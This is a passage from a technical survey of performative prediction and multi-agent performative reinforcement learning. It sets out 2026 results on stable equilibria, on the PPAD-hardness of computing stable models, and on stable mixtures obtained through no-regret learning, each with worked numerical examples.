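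Sahitaj and colleagues assume that for any fixed rules the game has a potential function, which rises by exactly as much as an agent's expected reward when that agent alone changes its policy. They also assume that the rewards and probabilities change by at most ωᵣ and ωₚ per unit of change in the policies. A stable equilibrium then always exists, and it is close to a Nash equilibrium if the performative effects are weak. Let g be the discount factor, so that a reward h steps ahead counts gʰ as much as one now, and let S be the number of situations. A unit change in the deployed policies can alter an agent's total reward through the rules by at most

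(ωᵣ + gωₚ√S/(1 − g)) / (1 − g).

With g = 0.99, four situations and both sensitivities at 0.001, this is about 20, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. Small effects at each step can add up to a large one over a long horizon.

In each round the agents deploy their policies, the rules change, and every agent then improves its own policy without coordinating with the others. Under policy gradient ascent, where each agent takes a step up the slope of its own reward, the guarantee bounds the most any agent could gain by deviating, averaged over the rounds. In at least one round this gain must be no larger than the average, so the policies deployed in that round are approximately stable. The average policy need not be stable, because deploying it would create a different game. The bound also includes an error that does not vanish with more rounds, and it contains the factor 1/(1 − g)⁵. At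 g = 0.99 this factor is ten billion, so the bound is uninformative unless the performative effects are very small.

Natural policy gradient does better in theory. It multiplies the probability of each action by an amount that grows exponentially with that action's advantage over the current policy. Over T rounds, the average gain from deviating falls to zero as 1/√T, and the policies themselves converge to a stable equilibrium if the update rule's fixed points are isolated. No rate is known for that convergence, and the 1/√T bound becomes weak if the agents ever give a best action a very low probability. Sahitaj and colleagues prove a rate for the final policies only when the agents' actions don't affect which situation comes next. In that case, repeated retraining with a strong enough penalty comes within a chosen distance of an approximately stable equilibrium in finite time.

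Their experiments simulate two standard games, a safe-distancing game and a congestion game. Stronger performative effects slowed convergence, and natural policy gradient usually converged faster. At the stronger settings of the distancing game, the policies reached a region and seemed to oscillate inside it. The main plots show the policies' distance from the average of the last ten in the same run. This distance shows whether the policies stopped changing, but not how much an agent could still gain by deviating.

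*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes the assumptions about the rules by settling for a weaker guarantee. Following that year's work on stable mixtures, it studies a random choice among all the sets of policies deployed so far. If each agent repeatedly shifts probability toward actions that have done well, this mixture becomes locally stable at a rate of 1/√T, even if the rules change abruptly with the policies and the game has no potential function. Local stability means that no agent can gain by changing its actions when each situation keeps the weight it has under the deployed policies. The rate can be slow. With g = 0.99, four situations and two actions per agent, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 only after about 140 million rounds.

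A two-player example of Mandal's shows that a locally stable strategy can also miss large gains. Player 1 must pass ten steps in a row and chooses action 1 or 2 at each. Player 2, who wants player 1 to fail, decides which action is safe. The safe action always succeeds, and the other fails 20% of the time. Suppose player 1 picks at random at every step, while player 2 flips a coin once to decide which action is safe at all ten steps. Player 1 reaches the end with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At any single step neither action is better on average, so the mixture is locally stable. But if player 1 always chose action 1, the probability would be 100% when action 1 is safe and 11% when it isn't, or 55% on average. Repeating the choice helps because player 1 is more likely to reach the later steps when action 1 is safe.

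The rules in this example are fixed, so the difficulty comes from having two players rather than from performative effects. Global stability requires that no alternative policy would do better against the mixture. Mandal proves global stability for potential games, up to an error proportional to how strongly the deployed policies change the potential function. The guarantees for learning from samples also assume that an agent can draw fresh data after the environment has fully responded to each deployment. Mandal leaves open what happens when the environment adjusts gradually or remembers earlier policies.

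## January 2026: How hard it is to compute a stable model

Retraining can fail even when a stable model is easy to find, as it did when the trip-time forecasts swung ever farther from 30 minutes. Until 2026 nobody knew whether another method could find stable models quickly whenever retraining fails. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that no method can quickly find a stable model for every problem with ρ above 1, unless a large family of problems that look hard can all be solved quickly.

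### Solutions that exist but are hard to find

That family is PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, although nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. A colouring puzzle illustrates this. A large triangle is divided into many small ones, and its own three corners are coloured red, green and blue. Any other small-triangle corner on an outer side must take the colour of one of that side's two ends, while those inside can have any colour. Sperner's lemma guarantees that some small triangle has corners of all three colours.

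To find it, we enter from the red–green side through an edge with one red and one green end, and leave each small triangle through its other red–green edge. A triangle with no second red–green edge must have a blue corner, so the walk ends at a solution. Some walks lead back out, but the red–green side has an odd number of red–green edges, so at least one walk does not. A short formula can colour a triangle with 2¹⁰⁰ points on each side, and the walk may then be far too long to follow.

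PPAD is the class of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by an argument of this kind. A method is fast if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, would give one for every problem in the class. A proof that P = NP would show that all these problems have fast methods, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described that question as unsolved in late November.

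### The theorem

Let τ be the error that the learner will tolerate. A model θ is τ-stable if, on the data it brings about itself,

(slope of the average loss at θ) · (θ − φ) ≤ τ

for every allowed model φ. With a convex loss, no other model can then have a loss more than τ lower on those data.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a τ-stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is at most 1 + τ/0.0147. This limit is 1.68 for a tolerance of 0.01 and 1.068 for a tolerance of 0.001. The result holds for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model, even if the learner knows the distribution map exactly. Farina and Perdomo list the problem as PPAD-complete when ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, which corresponds to a fixed tolerance.

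Retraining moves a τ-stable model by at most √(τ/γ), but the model may still be far from any exactly stable one. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) makes the same distinction for fixed points in general, between a point that is almost fixed and a point that is close to a fixed point. When ρ is below 1, a model that retraining moves by δ is within δ/(1 − ρ) of the stable model, but there is no such bound when ρ is above 1.

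### Encoding a hard problem

The proof turns other problems into performative prediction problems. Let the loss be ½‖θ − z‖², and suppose that deploying θ always produces the single data point z = g(θ). The best model for that point is the point itself, so retraining replaces θ by g(θ), and a stable model is a fixed point of g. This loss has β = γ = 1, so ρ is the sensitivity of g.

Any hard fixed-point problem T could take the place of g, but its sensitivity K might be large. Anagnostides and colleagues reduce it by moving the data only part of the way:

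g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

This map has the same fixed points as T, and its sensitivity is at most 1 − λ + λK. However, g(θ) − θ is only λ times T(θ) − θ, so the tolerance must shrink by the same factor. With K = 5 and λ = 0.01, ρ is at most 1.04, but solving the original problem to within 0.1 requires a model that retraining moves by at most 0.001. The hard cases therefore approach ρ = 1 only as the tolerance shrinks.

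For the linear version, the hard problem comes from Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*. Given a matrix A and a list b, the task is to find θ, with every entry between 0 and 1, such that

(Aθ + b) · (φ − θ) ≥ −τ′

for every other such list φ. Its hardness derives from games in which many players each choose between two actions, and θᵢ can be read as the probability that player i chooses the first. The problem is PPAD-complete for some fixed τ′, even if the absolute values in each row and each column of A add up to at most 1.

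Now let g(θ) = θ − λ(Aθ + b). The gradient of the loss at θ, on the data that θ produces, is θ − g(θ) = λ(Aθ + b). A model that is stable to within τ = λτ′ therefore solves the original problem. The bounds on A ensure that ρ ≤ 1 + λ, and setting τ′ = 0.0147 gives the theorem.

A game of matching pennies shows the encoding at work. Player 1 wants the two choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. With λ = 0.1, the data are

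g(θ) = (θ₁ + 0.1(θ₂ − ½), θ₂ − 0.1(θ₁ − ½)).

The only stable model is (½, ½), the game's equilibrium. Retraining spirals away from it, and the distance grows by about 0.5% per round until the model reaches the edge of its range. This game is easy to solve by hand, but the hard instances link many players.

Because ρ is so close to 1, a small penalty on large weights, κ‖θ‖²/2 with κ = 68τ, is enough to bring it down to 1. But the penalty also moves the stable model. If even one parameter settles at ½, the penalty adds κ/4, or 17 times the tolerance τ, to the error on the original problem.

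### Close to the threshold

When ρ is at most 1, a stable model can be computed efficiently, even where retraining is slow or fails. At ρ = 0.999, retraining may need about 6,900 rounds to reduce its error a thousandfold. The ellipsoid method avoids this delay by using only the direction in which each refit moves the model. Refitting never takes a model farther from a stable one in this range of ρ, so the stable model must lie on the side toward which the refit moved, and the learner can discard the other half of its search region. The number of steps grows polynomially in the number of parameters d and log(1/τ), however close ρ is to 1.

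A simpler method, Halpern iteration, averages each refit with the starting model and gives the starting model less weight every round. If the outcome is always −θ and the loss is squared error, then ρ = 1 and retraining starting from θ = 1 alternates between −1 and 1. Halpern iteration from the same start gives 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and so on, approaching the stable model at 0. The number of rounds Halpern iteration needs is proportional to 1/τ.

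Both methods assume exact refits. In September 2026, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gave the first finite-sample guarantee at ρ = 1, using about d log(1/τ) deployments. When ρ is just above 1, the paper's bound on the model's excess loss grows in proportion to ρ − 1.

Anagnostides and colleagues also extend the ellipsoid method slightly past the threshold, to values of ρ − 1 of order τ⁴. They note that a 2025 method of Jelena Diakonikolas allows ρ − 1 of order τ, but takes time that grows as a power of 1/τ instead of log(1/τ). The upper end of the tractable range and the lower end of the hard range therefore approach 1 at the same rate as the tolerance shrinks.

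This comparison leaves out the number of parameters, d. The diagonal of a d-dimensional cube is √d times its side, and converting between the error measures adds another factor of √d, so Diakonikolas's condition becomes roughly ρ ≤ 1 + τ/d. With 100 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, this bound is 1.00001, while the hardness theorem allows ρ up to 1.068. The transition is sharp in τ, but the gap between the two bounds may be wide when d is large.

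### Counting retraining calls

In the same paper, Anagnostides and colleagues prove another lower bound, which needs no unproved assumption. If a learner can get information about the population only by deploying a model and refitting exactly, any method may need a number of refits that grows exponentially with d. This holds even when the tolerance is fixed and ρ − 1 is only proportional to the tolerance.

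The bound rests on a 1989 theorem of Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis. Finding a point that T moves by at most τ can take at least a constant times

((1/τ − 10)K)^(d−2)

evaluations, where K is now the sensitivity of T(θ) − θ. For τ = 0.05 and K = 1, every extra parameter multiplies the bound by ten. Since λ is known, each refit under the damped map g reveals exactly as much as an evaluation of T.

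The linear instances are hard for a different reason. A learner could determine A and b exactly from d + 1 well-chosen deployments, but computing a stable model from A and b would still be hard.

Problems with few parameters are easier. With one parameter and a continuous response, a learner can always find a stable model by bisection, whatever ρ is. With two parameters, Anagnostides and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness only for an exponentially small tolerance. Their proof builds Sperner's puzzle into the data's response by giving each colour a direction. The three directions sum to zero, so they can cancel only where all three colours meet. This result holds for almost any convex set of allowed models, including a ball, which is often used to limit the size of a model's weights.

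### The same instance with many learners

Anagnostides and colleagues state their results for a single learner, but their linear construction also implies hardness for several. The loss ½‖θ − z‖² is a sum of terms ½(θᵢ − zᵢ)², and in a cube each parameter can vary independently of the others. So let learner i control only θᵢ, with loss ½(θᵢ − zᵢ)² and data zᵢ = gᵢ(θ). The stable equilibria of these d learners are exactly the stable models of the original problem. If the other models stayed fixed, each learner could solve its one-parameter problem by bisection, so all the difficulty comes from the learners' effects on one another.

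The single learner's error is the sum of the d learners' errors, so if each learner is within τ of its best response, the sum could be as large as dτ. On its own, the theorem therefore shows hardness only for individual errors of about τ/d. But Bernasconi and colleagues also prove that their problem stays PPAD-complete when only one entry of θ changes at a time and each entry has a fixed tolerance. Hardness therefore also holds for an error of τ per learner, possibly with a constant other than 0.0147.

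Feedback strength translates less directly. When each of d learners has one parameter, each learner's individual strength is between 1 − λ and 1 + λ, so the combined ρ of Narang and colleagues is about √d, or 10 for 100 learners. If two learners held half the parameters each, it would be about 1.41. The construction therefore does not show that hardness begins just above a combined ρ of 1 when each learner has one parameter.

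Mahrous and Di Pietro's matrix of pairwise effects gives a closer match. Each row sums to at most 1 + λ here, so the spectral radius is at most 1 + λ. Retraining converges when the spectral radius is below 1, and the hard instances lie just above that, with λ proportional to the tolerated error. This is better evidence for a threshold at 1 than Mahrous and Di Pietro's own construction, which depends on very noisy data.

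The hardness of computing a stable equilibrium also limits what learners can achieve by adapting to one another. If some learning rule always brought them to an approximately stable equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, and a computer could simulate each round quickly, the simulation would solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly. Learners cannot always avoid this limit by taking smaller steps or taking turns. Geometric decay in the population does not remove it either, because the stable equilibria stay the same.

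### Where the result does not apply

PPAD-hardness is about the hardest problems at a given ρ, and typical ones may be much easier. In the credit simulation, retraining converged with ρ near 8,700.

Some structures rule out the hard cases. One is a symmetric A in the linear construction, which means that any two learners affect each other equally and in the same direction. The slopes are then the derivatives of a single potential function, ½θ · Aθ + b · θ, and moving downhill on it leads to an approximately stable equilibrium. Piliouras and Yu's forecasters also have a potential function. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that gradient descent solves such problems in polynomial time unless the required precision is exponentially fine. Matching pennies has no such function, because one player tries to match the other's choice while the other tries to avoid a match.

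Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding a stable model is also easier in the usual version of strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision, but they leave the question open. They prove that the problem is PPAD-hard if the institution also controls the cost of each change, for example through audits. Separately, they show that it is hard to find even a locally optimal classifier, meaning one that the institution could not improve by changing one person's label.

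The theorem concerns a learner that must settle on a single model. Farina and Perdomo showed in February 2026 that a learner can avoid this computational difficulty by choosing at random among several models.

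## February to November 2026: Stability by randomising over past models

Randomising over models can give a kind of stability even when no single model is stable. Farina and Perdomo introduce the idea with an example from Perdomo and colleagues. The model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. A forecast above 1/2 causes the outcome 0, and any other forecast causes the outcome 1. No forecast is stable, because none is the best fit to the outcome it causes. Repeatedly retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

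Jumps like this occur when people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools, which often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at that threshold.

Now suppose the learner retrains on all past outcomes, so that its forecast is their average. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. From the third round on, the forecast is exactly 1/2 in odd rounds and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in each even round t. (The formula printed in the paper has the forecasts approach 1/2 from below, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) The outcomes keep alternating, but the forecasts converge to 1/2, which is also the optimal forecast.

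### Stable mixtures

A stable mixture is a random choice among models that no single model beats on the data the mixture brings about. To use a mixture μ, the learner draws a model θ from it, deploys θ, and sees data from D(θ). The mixture is stable to within τ if, for every allowed model φ,

average of ℓ(z; θ) ≤ average of ℓ(z; φ) + τ.

Both averages use the same draws of θ from μ and z from D(θ). A school department could draw θ separately for each student. Farina and Perdomo argue that this fits how people behave, since students respond to the prediction they receive, not to the mixture it came from. If the mixture is stable, the department has no reason, based on its records, to retrain.

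In the jump example, if the learner mixes 1/2 and a forecast slightly above it in equal parts, the outcome is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The mixture's loss is just over 1/4, while the best single forecast for those data, 1/2, has a loss of exactly 1/4. The learner can make this gap arbitrarily small, but not zero.

The theorem says how to find such mixtures. In each round t, an online algorithm chooses a model θₜ and then sees one example zₜ. Its regret after T rounds is

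Regret(T) = sum of ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − smallest possible sum of ℓ(zₜ; φ) for a fixed model φ.

A no-regret algorithm keeps this sum growing more slowly than T, even if an opponent picks each example after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a learner deploys the models chosen by such an algorithm, the equal-weight mixture of all T models is stable to within Regret(T)/T. They place no condition on the distribution map.

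In the jump example, retraining on all past outcomes reduces the gap to about 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. Retraining on only the latest outcome fails because it has regret. It loses 1 each round, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have lost 1/4 each round on the same outcomes.

### Why the distribution map can be anything

The proof takes a fixed alternative φ and compares two quantities in each round. Let aₜ be the observed difference ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; φ), and let Aₜ be the average of that difference over the whole distribution D(θₜ). The mixture's loss exceeds the loss of φ by the average of the Aₜ, which equals

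average of aₜ + average of (Aₜ − aₜ).

The first term is at most Regret(T)/T by the definition of regret. For the second term, we use the fact that the algorithm is deterministic, so past examples determine θₜ before zₜ arrives. Given those examples, zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so the expected value of aₜ is Aₜ. The differences Aₜ − aₜ therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and their sum has mean zero. Averaged over the random examples, the gap is at most Regret(T)/T.

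The convergence proofs for a single stable model had to bound the distance between D(θ) and D(φ), the data distributions that two different models produce. This proof doesn't compare the two distributions, so it still holds when there is a jump between them.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, had proved a narrower result in the same way. In that paper, predictions can change a yes-or-no outcome but not people's features. The algorithm aims for calibration, which means that events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time, including within chosen groups. Randomising over its past predictors gives a calibrated forecast however outcomes respond to predictions. The 1954 results of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon required outcomes to respond continuously to forecasts and gave no practical way to find such a forecast. Perdomo also showed that a predictor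 with the right kind of calibration is stable under squared error.

### How quickly the gap shrinks

The rate depends on the loss, because known algorithms have different regret for different losses. In the table, G is the largest slope of the loss on any example, w is the greatest distance between two allowed models, and d is the number of parameters. The numerical columns use G = w = γ = a = 1 and d = 10.

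| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the gap | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent, steps shrinking as 1/√t | 3Gw/(2√T) | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| Strongly convex | Retraining on all past data, or gradient descent with steps 1/(γt) | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) | 0.0005 | 0.000007 |
| Squared or log loss | Online Newton step | 2(1/a + Gw)d ln T/T | 0.037 | 0.0006 |

The last row covers two of the most common losses in machine learning. On a single example with features x, the squared error (y − θ · x)² stays the same if θ moves at right angles to x, so it is not strongly convex. But it is exp-concave, meaning its curvature in any direction is at least the constant a times the square of its slope in that direction. The online Newton step uses this property, though with these constants its bound is better than that of plain gradient descent only after about 90,000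 rounds.

For strongly convex losses, the rate matches the earlier 1/T rate for greedy deployment up to a logarithmic factor, and it does not require ρ below 1. However, the earlier result bounds the distance from the latest model to the stable one, while the new result bounds how much switching away from the mixture could reduce the loss.

These bounds hold on average over many repetitions of the whole process. Farina and Perdomo also give a bound for a single run, but it shrinks more slowly, at a rate of about √(d ln T/T). In the strongly convex case with 10,000 rounds, it guarantees a gap of at most about 0.25 with 95% probability, compared with 0.0005 on average. They leave open whether a single run can have the faster rate.

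The guarantees in all three rows require a convex loss, and using a mixture does not remove this requirement in general. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) gives an example in which the outcome z always equals the forecast θ and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Every forecast then has the highest possible loss on its own data, and every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4. The guarantees therefore do not extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters.

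### Several learners and populations that remember

The same proof works for several learners, because a rival's model is one more thing that affects a learner's data. If every learner runs a no-regret algorithm, the mixture of the T lists of models they deployed is stable to within the largest average regret among them, meaning that no learner could do better on average by more than that amount by switching to a fixed model. Farina and Perdomo need no limit on the combined ρ, the number of learners or their influence. Influence still matters indirectly, because prices that swing more widely make the slopes steeper, which raises G, so the same guarantee takes more rounds.

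The draws in this mixture are correlated because it picks one past round at random and uses every learner's model from that round. To see why this matters, suppose two rating agencies forecast whether a company will default, with 1 for default and 0 for survival. If either forecasts a default, lenders withdraw and the company defaults. A mixture in which both agencies say 0 half the time and both say 1 half the time is always right. If each agency instead chose its forecast by tossing its own coin, its average squared error would be 1/4, and a constant forecast of 75% would do better, with 3/16.

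Farina and Perdomo defend the correlation as a natural result of the learners' shared history. That is a good reason to use it when describing what happened over the T rounds, but competitors would have to share a random draw to keep using the mixture afterwards.

For populations with memory, the data in round t may depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. Brown and colleagues needed ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1 for retraining to converge. A no-regret algorithm needs no such condition, but it guarantees only a stable sequence, meaning that over the T rounds, no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that arrived. Farina and Perdomo settle for this because, with arbitrary memory, the data may never approach any limit.

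A stable sequence may not stay stable if the learner replays it in a different order. Suppose drivers avoid a road the day after a forecast of heavy traffic and return to it the day after a forecast of light traffic. An app that alternates between "heavy" and "light" can then be right every day. If it instead drew one of its past forecasts at random each morning, it would be wrong half the time, and constantly forecasting a 50% chance of heavy traffic would give half the squared error.

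Farina and Perdomo treat rivals and memory separately, but their proof also covers both together. When several learners face a population with memory, the data depend on every model that any of them has deployed. The proof assumes only that the learner commits to its model before seeing zₜ, and that zₜ is a fresh draw from whatever distribution the full history has produced. So any learner that uses a no-regret algorithm gets a stable sequence, even if its rivals use other methods. An analyst therefore doesn't need to distinguish the effects of a rival's retraining from those of investors' memory.

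### Models that never settle

The theorem doesn't establish whether the models converge. Take the seven share-price analysts, whose forecasts of a price with a = 10 and λ = 0.15 rose without limit when they retrained on the latest price. The theorem needs a bounded range, so suppose their forecasts are capped at 1,000. If they retrain on the latest price, their forecasts rise from 0 to the cap in 37 rounds. If they train on all past prices instead, their forecasts are about 90 after 1,000 rounds and 210 after a million, and take about 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds to reach the cap.

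This partly supports Farina and Perdomo's claim that common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops, since the loop remains but has become extremely slow. Yet the forecasts are always too low, by about 20 after a million rounds, even though average regret is only about 0.003. Regret is this small because prices drifted so much that no constant forecast would have done much better. Repeating the latest price would have been almost exactly right on the same data, but regret here only compares the analysts with fixed models, which excludes that strategy.

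Not every popular updating rule has low regret. The chaotic learners of Piliouras and Yu keep the same learning rate forever, while the gradient descent in the table takes smaller and smaller steps. In their simulated problem, a learner with weight p on the first feature loses more than a fixed weight of 0.7 would on the same data, by

10(2L + 1)(p − 0.7)².

With L = 14 and η = 0.05, this averages about 21 per round over the first dozen rounds, out of a loss of roughly 640. Regret grows in proportion to T as long as the weight keeps swinging, so the theorem does not apply. The formula also implies that if these identical learners all used the same no-regret algorithm from the same starting point, p would have to be close to 0.7 in almost every round, so chaos could not last.

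### When the world drifts as well

Lee and Zrnic use a stricter standard for data that also change for outside reasons. The share α that does not respond to the model, and the data from that share, can vary from round to round. Each round then has its own stable model, and Lee and Zrnic compare the learner's total loss with the total loss of this sequence of stable models.

For retraining on the latest data, they bound the excess by

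(K/(1 − r)) × (initial distance from the stable model + total distance the stable model moves).

K bounds how fast the performative risk can change with the model, and r, which must be below 1, is (1 − α)ρ for the smallest α in any round. The share of outside data weakens the feedback, but it also moves the target if those data are erratic.

Suppose half of the toy bank's borrowers pay no attention to its rates, and their default rate alternates between 4% and 12%. The stable prediction then alternates between 5.3% and 10.7%. A bank that retrains on the latest data is one round late, so it predicts 6.4% when 9.6% default and 9.6% when 6.4% default. Training on all past data would bring its prediction to a constant 8%, which is off by only 2 percentage points each time. But if the inattentive borrowers' default rate rose slowly and steadily, the latest data would be the better guide, and a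 prediction based on all past data would fall further and further behind.

Lee and Zrnic found the same trade-off in a simulation based on records of 30,000 credit-card customers, some of whose features shifted in response to the model. Regret was lower if the share of outside data shrank quickly when that data changed at random every round, but when it stayed fixed, regret was lowest if all the data came from outside. Farina and Perdomo's theorem covers all of these cases without limiting r, but only against a fixed alternative.

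### Alternatives judged on the wrong data

More seriously, regret measures each alternative's loss on data that other models caused. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) had raised a similar objection to ordinary regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. If an opponent reacts to the player's past actions, regret compares the player's loss with the loss in an impossible situation, where the opponent reacts to the actions the player took while the player takes different ones. They proposed policy regret, which is the player's loss minus the loss it would have had by using the best alternative from the start, with the opponent reacting to that alternative.

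The half-and-half bank shows how much the comparison matters. It has settled on predicting 8%, where its loss is 0.0736, and the alternative is to predict zero.

| Standard | What the alternative changes | Default rate | Loss from predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret in Farina and Perdomo | Only the prediction | 8% | 0.080 |
| Ordinary regret in Arora and colleagues | The prediction and this round's response to it | 6% | 0.060 |
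| Policy regret | Every prediction since the start | 4% | 0.040 |

The bank should keep predicting 8% by the first standard, but switch by the other two. If it always predicted zero, it would have no policy regret, but it would have regret in Farina and Perdomo's sense, because 4% would fit its data better.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that ordinary regret "does not admit any natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive," but Farina and Perdomo's theorem gives their version one. It measures whether retraining would look worthwhile from the learner's own records, but not what would happen if the learner retrained.

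Unlimited memory also makes it necessary to settle for a weaker goal than low policy regret. Arora and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is an opponent that makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their opponent makes the player lose 1 in every later round if the player's first action was a particular one, and nothing otherwise. A lender whose first model drove applicants away for good would be in this position. Its ordinary regret would be zero, because nothing it did later would change its losses.

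If the population remembers only the last m models, the learner can do better by holding each model for a block of rounds and treating the block's average loss as a single observation. Arora and colleagues show that this turns ordinary regret of order √T into policy regret of order T^(2/3) when the learner chooses from a finite list. However, for a bank choosing among ten credit models, with applicants in three groups that respond one round apart, the bound guarantees an average policy regret below 0.1 only after about four million rounds. Their version of ordinary regret also includes the population's current response to each alternative model, so this method cannot simply use the algorithms in the earlier table.

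### Stable but costly

Stability is compatible with the highest possible loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which the outcome is z = εθ and the loss is γθ²/2 − βθz. On its own data, a model's loss is

(γ/2 − εβ)θ².

The only stable model is 0, unless ρ is exactly 1. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, ρ is below 1, so retraining converges to 0 from any start. But the performative risk is −θ²/4, which is highest at 0. If models can range from −10 to 10, the risk is 0 at the stable model and −25 at either end. Widening the range makes this gap arbitrarily large.

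The same example has a much better stable mixture, in which the learner chooses −10 or 10 with equal probability. The learner's loss is then always −25, and no fixed model averages below 0 on the resulting data. However, a learner that retrains on all past data moves toward 0. The theorem guarantees that the learner reaches some stable mixture, but not that the mixture has low loss.

Perdomo proves that even a forecast that passes every calibration test, and is therefore stable, can have the highest performative risk and explain none of the variation in outcomes. One example is the stable 50% forecast in the biased-coin example when the coin has no natural bias and feedback is strong. Farina and Perdomo accept this limitation and ask which distribution maps make stable solutions optimal, as they are in the jump example.

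### Fewer models to deploy

An algorithm that deploys a new model for every example takes a lot of resources to run, and the resulting mixture may contain thousands of models. In the September paper's example, a social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper's method reaches a stable mixture with far fewer deployments, again for any distribution map, provided there is one learner and the population has no memory.

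In the jump example, the method repeatedly halves the range of possible forecasts. The learner first deploys 1/2 and sees the outcome 1. A higher forecast would have had a lower loss, so the learner discards every forecast below 1/2. It then deploys 3/4, sees the outcome 0, and discards everything above 3/4. It continues with 5/8, 9/16 and so on. After nine deployments it has tried both 1/2 and a forecast within 0.002 of it, which produce opposite outcomes. Putting about half the weight on each gives a mixture that is stable to within 0.001. Retraining on all past outcomes needs about 3,400 deployments to do as well.

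With more parameters, the learner uses the slope at each deployed model to cut away part of a many-dimensional search region. Once the region is small enough, a calculation on the recorded slopes finds the weights without further deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* shows that about d ln(1/τ) deployments are enough for d parameters and a tolerance of τ. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001 require about 70 deployments, compared with a million for gradient descent on a convex loss. The new method uses more data, roughly ten million examples instead of one million.

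When τ is below about 1/d, no method can improve on d ln(1/τ) deployments by more than logarithmic factors in d. The paper shows this by turning the problem of minimising an unknown convex function into a performative one, in which each deployment reveals exactly what one query about the function would. Known lower bounds on the number of queries therefore apply to deployments.

The mixtures that this method finds also meet a stricter condition than ordinary stable mixtures. If g(θ) is the average slope of the loss at θ on the data that θ produces, then for every allowed φ,

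average of g(θ) · (θ − φ) ≤ τ.

When the loss is strongly convex and ρ is at most 1, the mean of the models in such a mixture is stable to within τ. The learner can then deploy that single model instead of randomising, including when ρ = 1.

An ordinary stable mixture may not have this property. Let the outcome be 2θ/3, with θ between 0 and 1, and let the loss be half the squared error, so that ρ is 2/3 and the only stable model is 0. A mixture with weight 1/4 on the model 0 and 3/4 on the model 1 has an average loss of 1/24. The best fixed alternative is 1/2, whose average loss is also 1/24, so the mixture is stable. Its mean is 3/4, which produces an outcome of 1/2 and is not stable. The mixture does as well as the best fixed model because its forecast is high whenever the outcome is high. Replacing the mixture with a single model removes this advantage.
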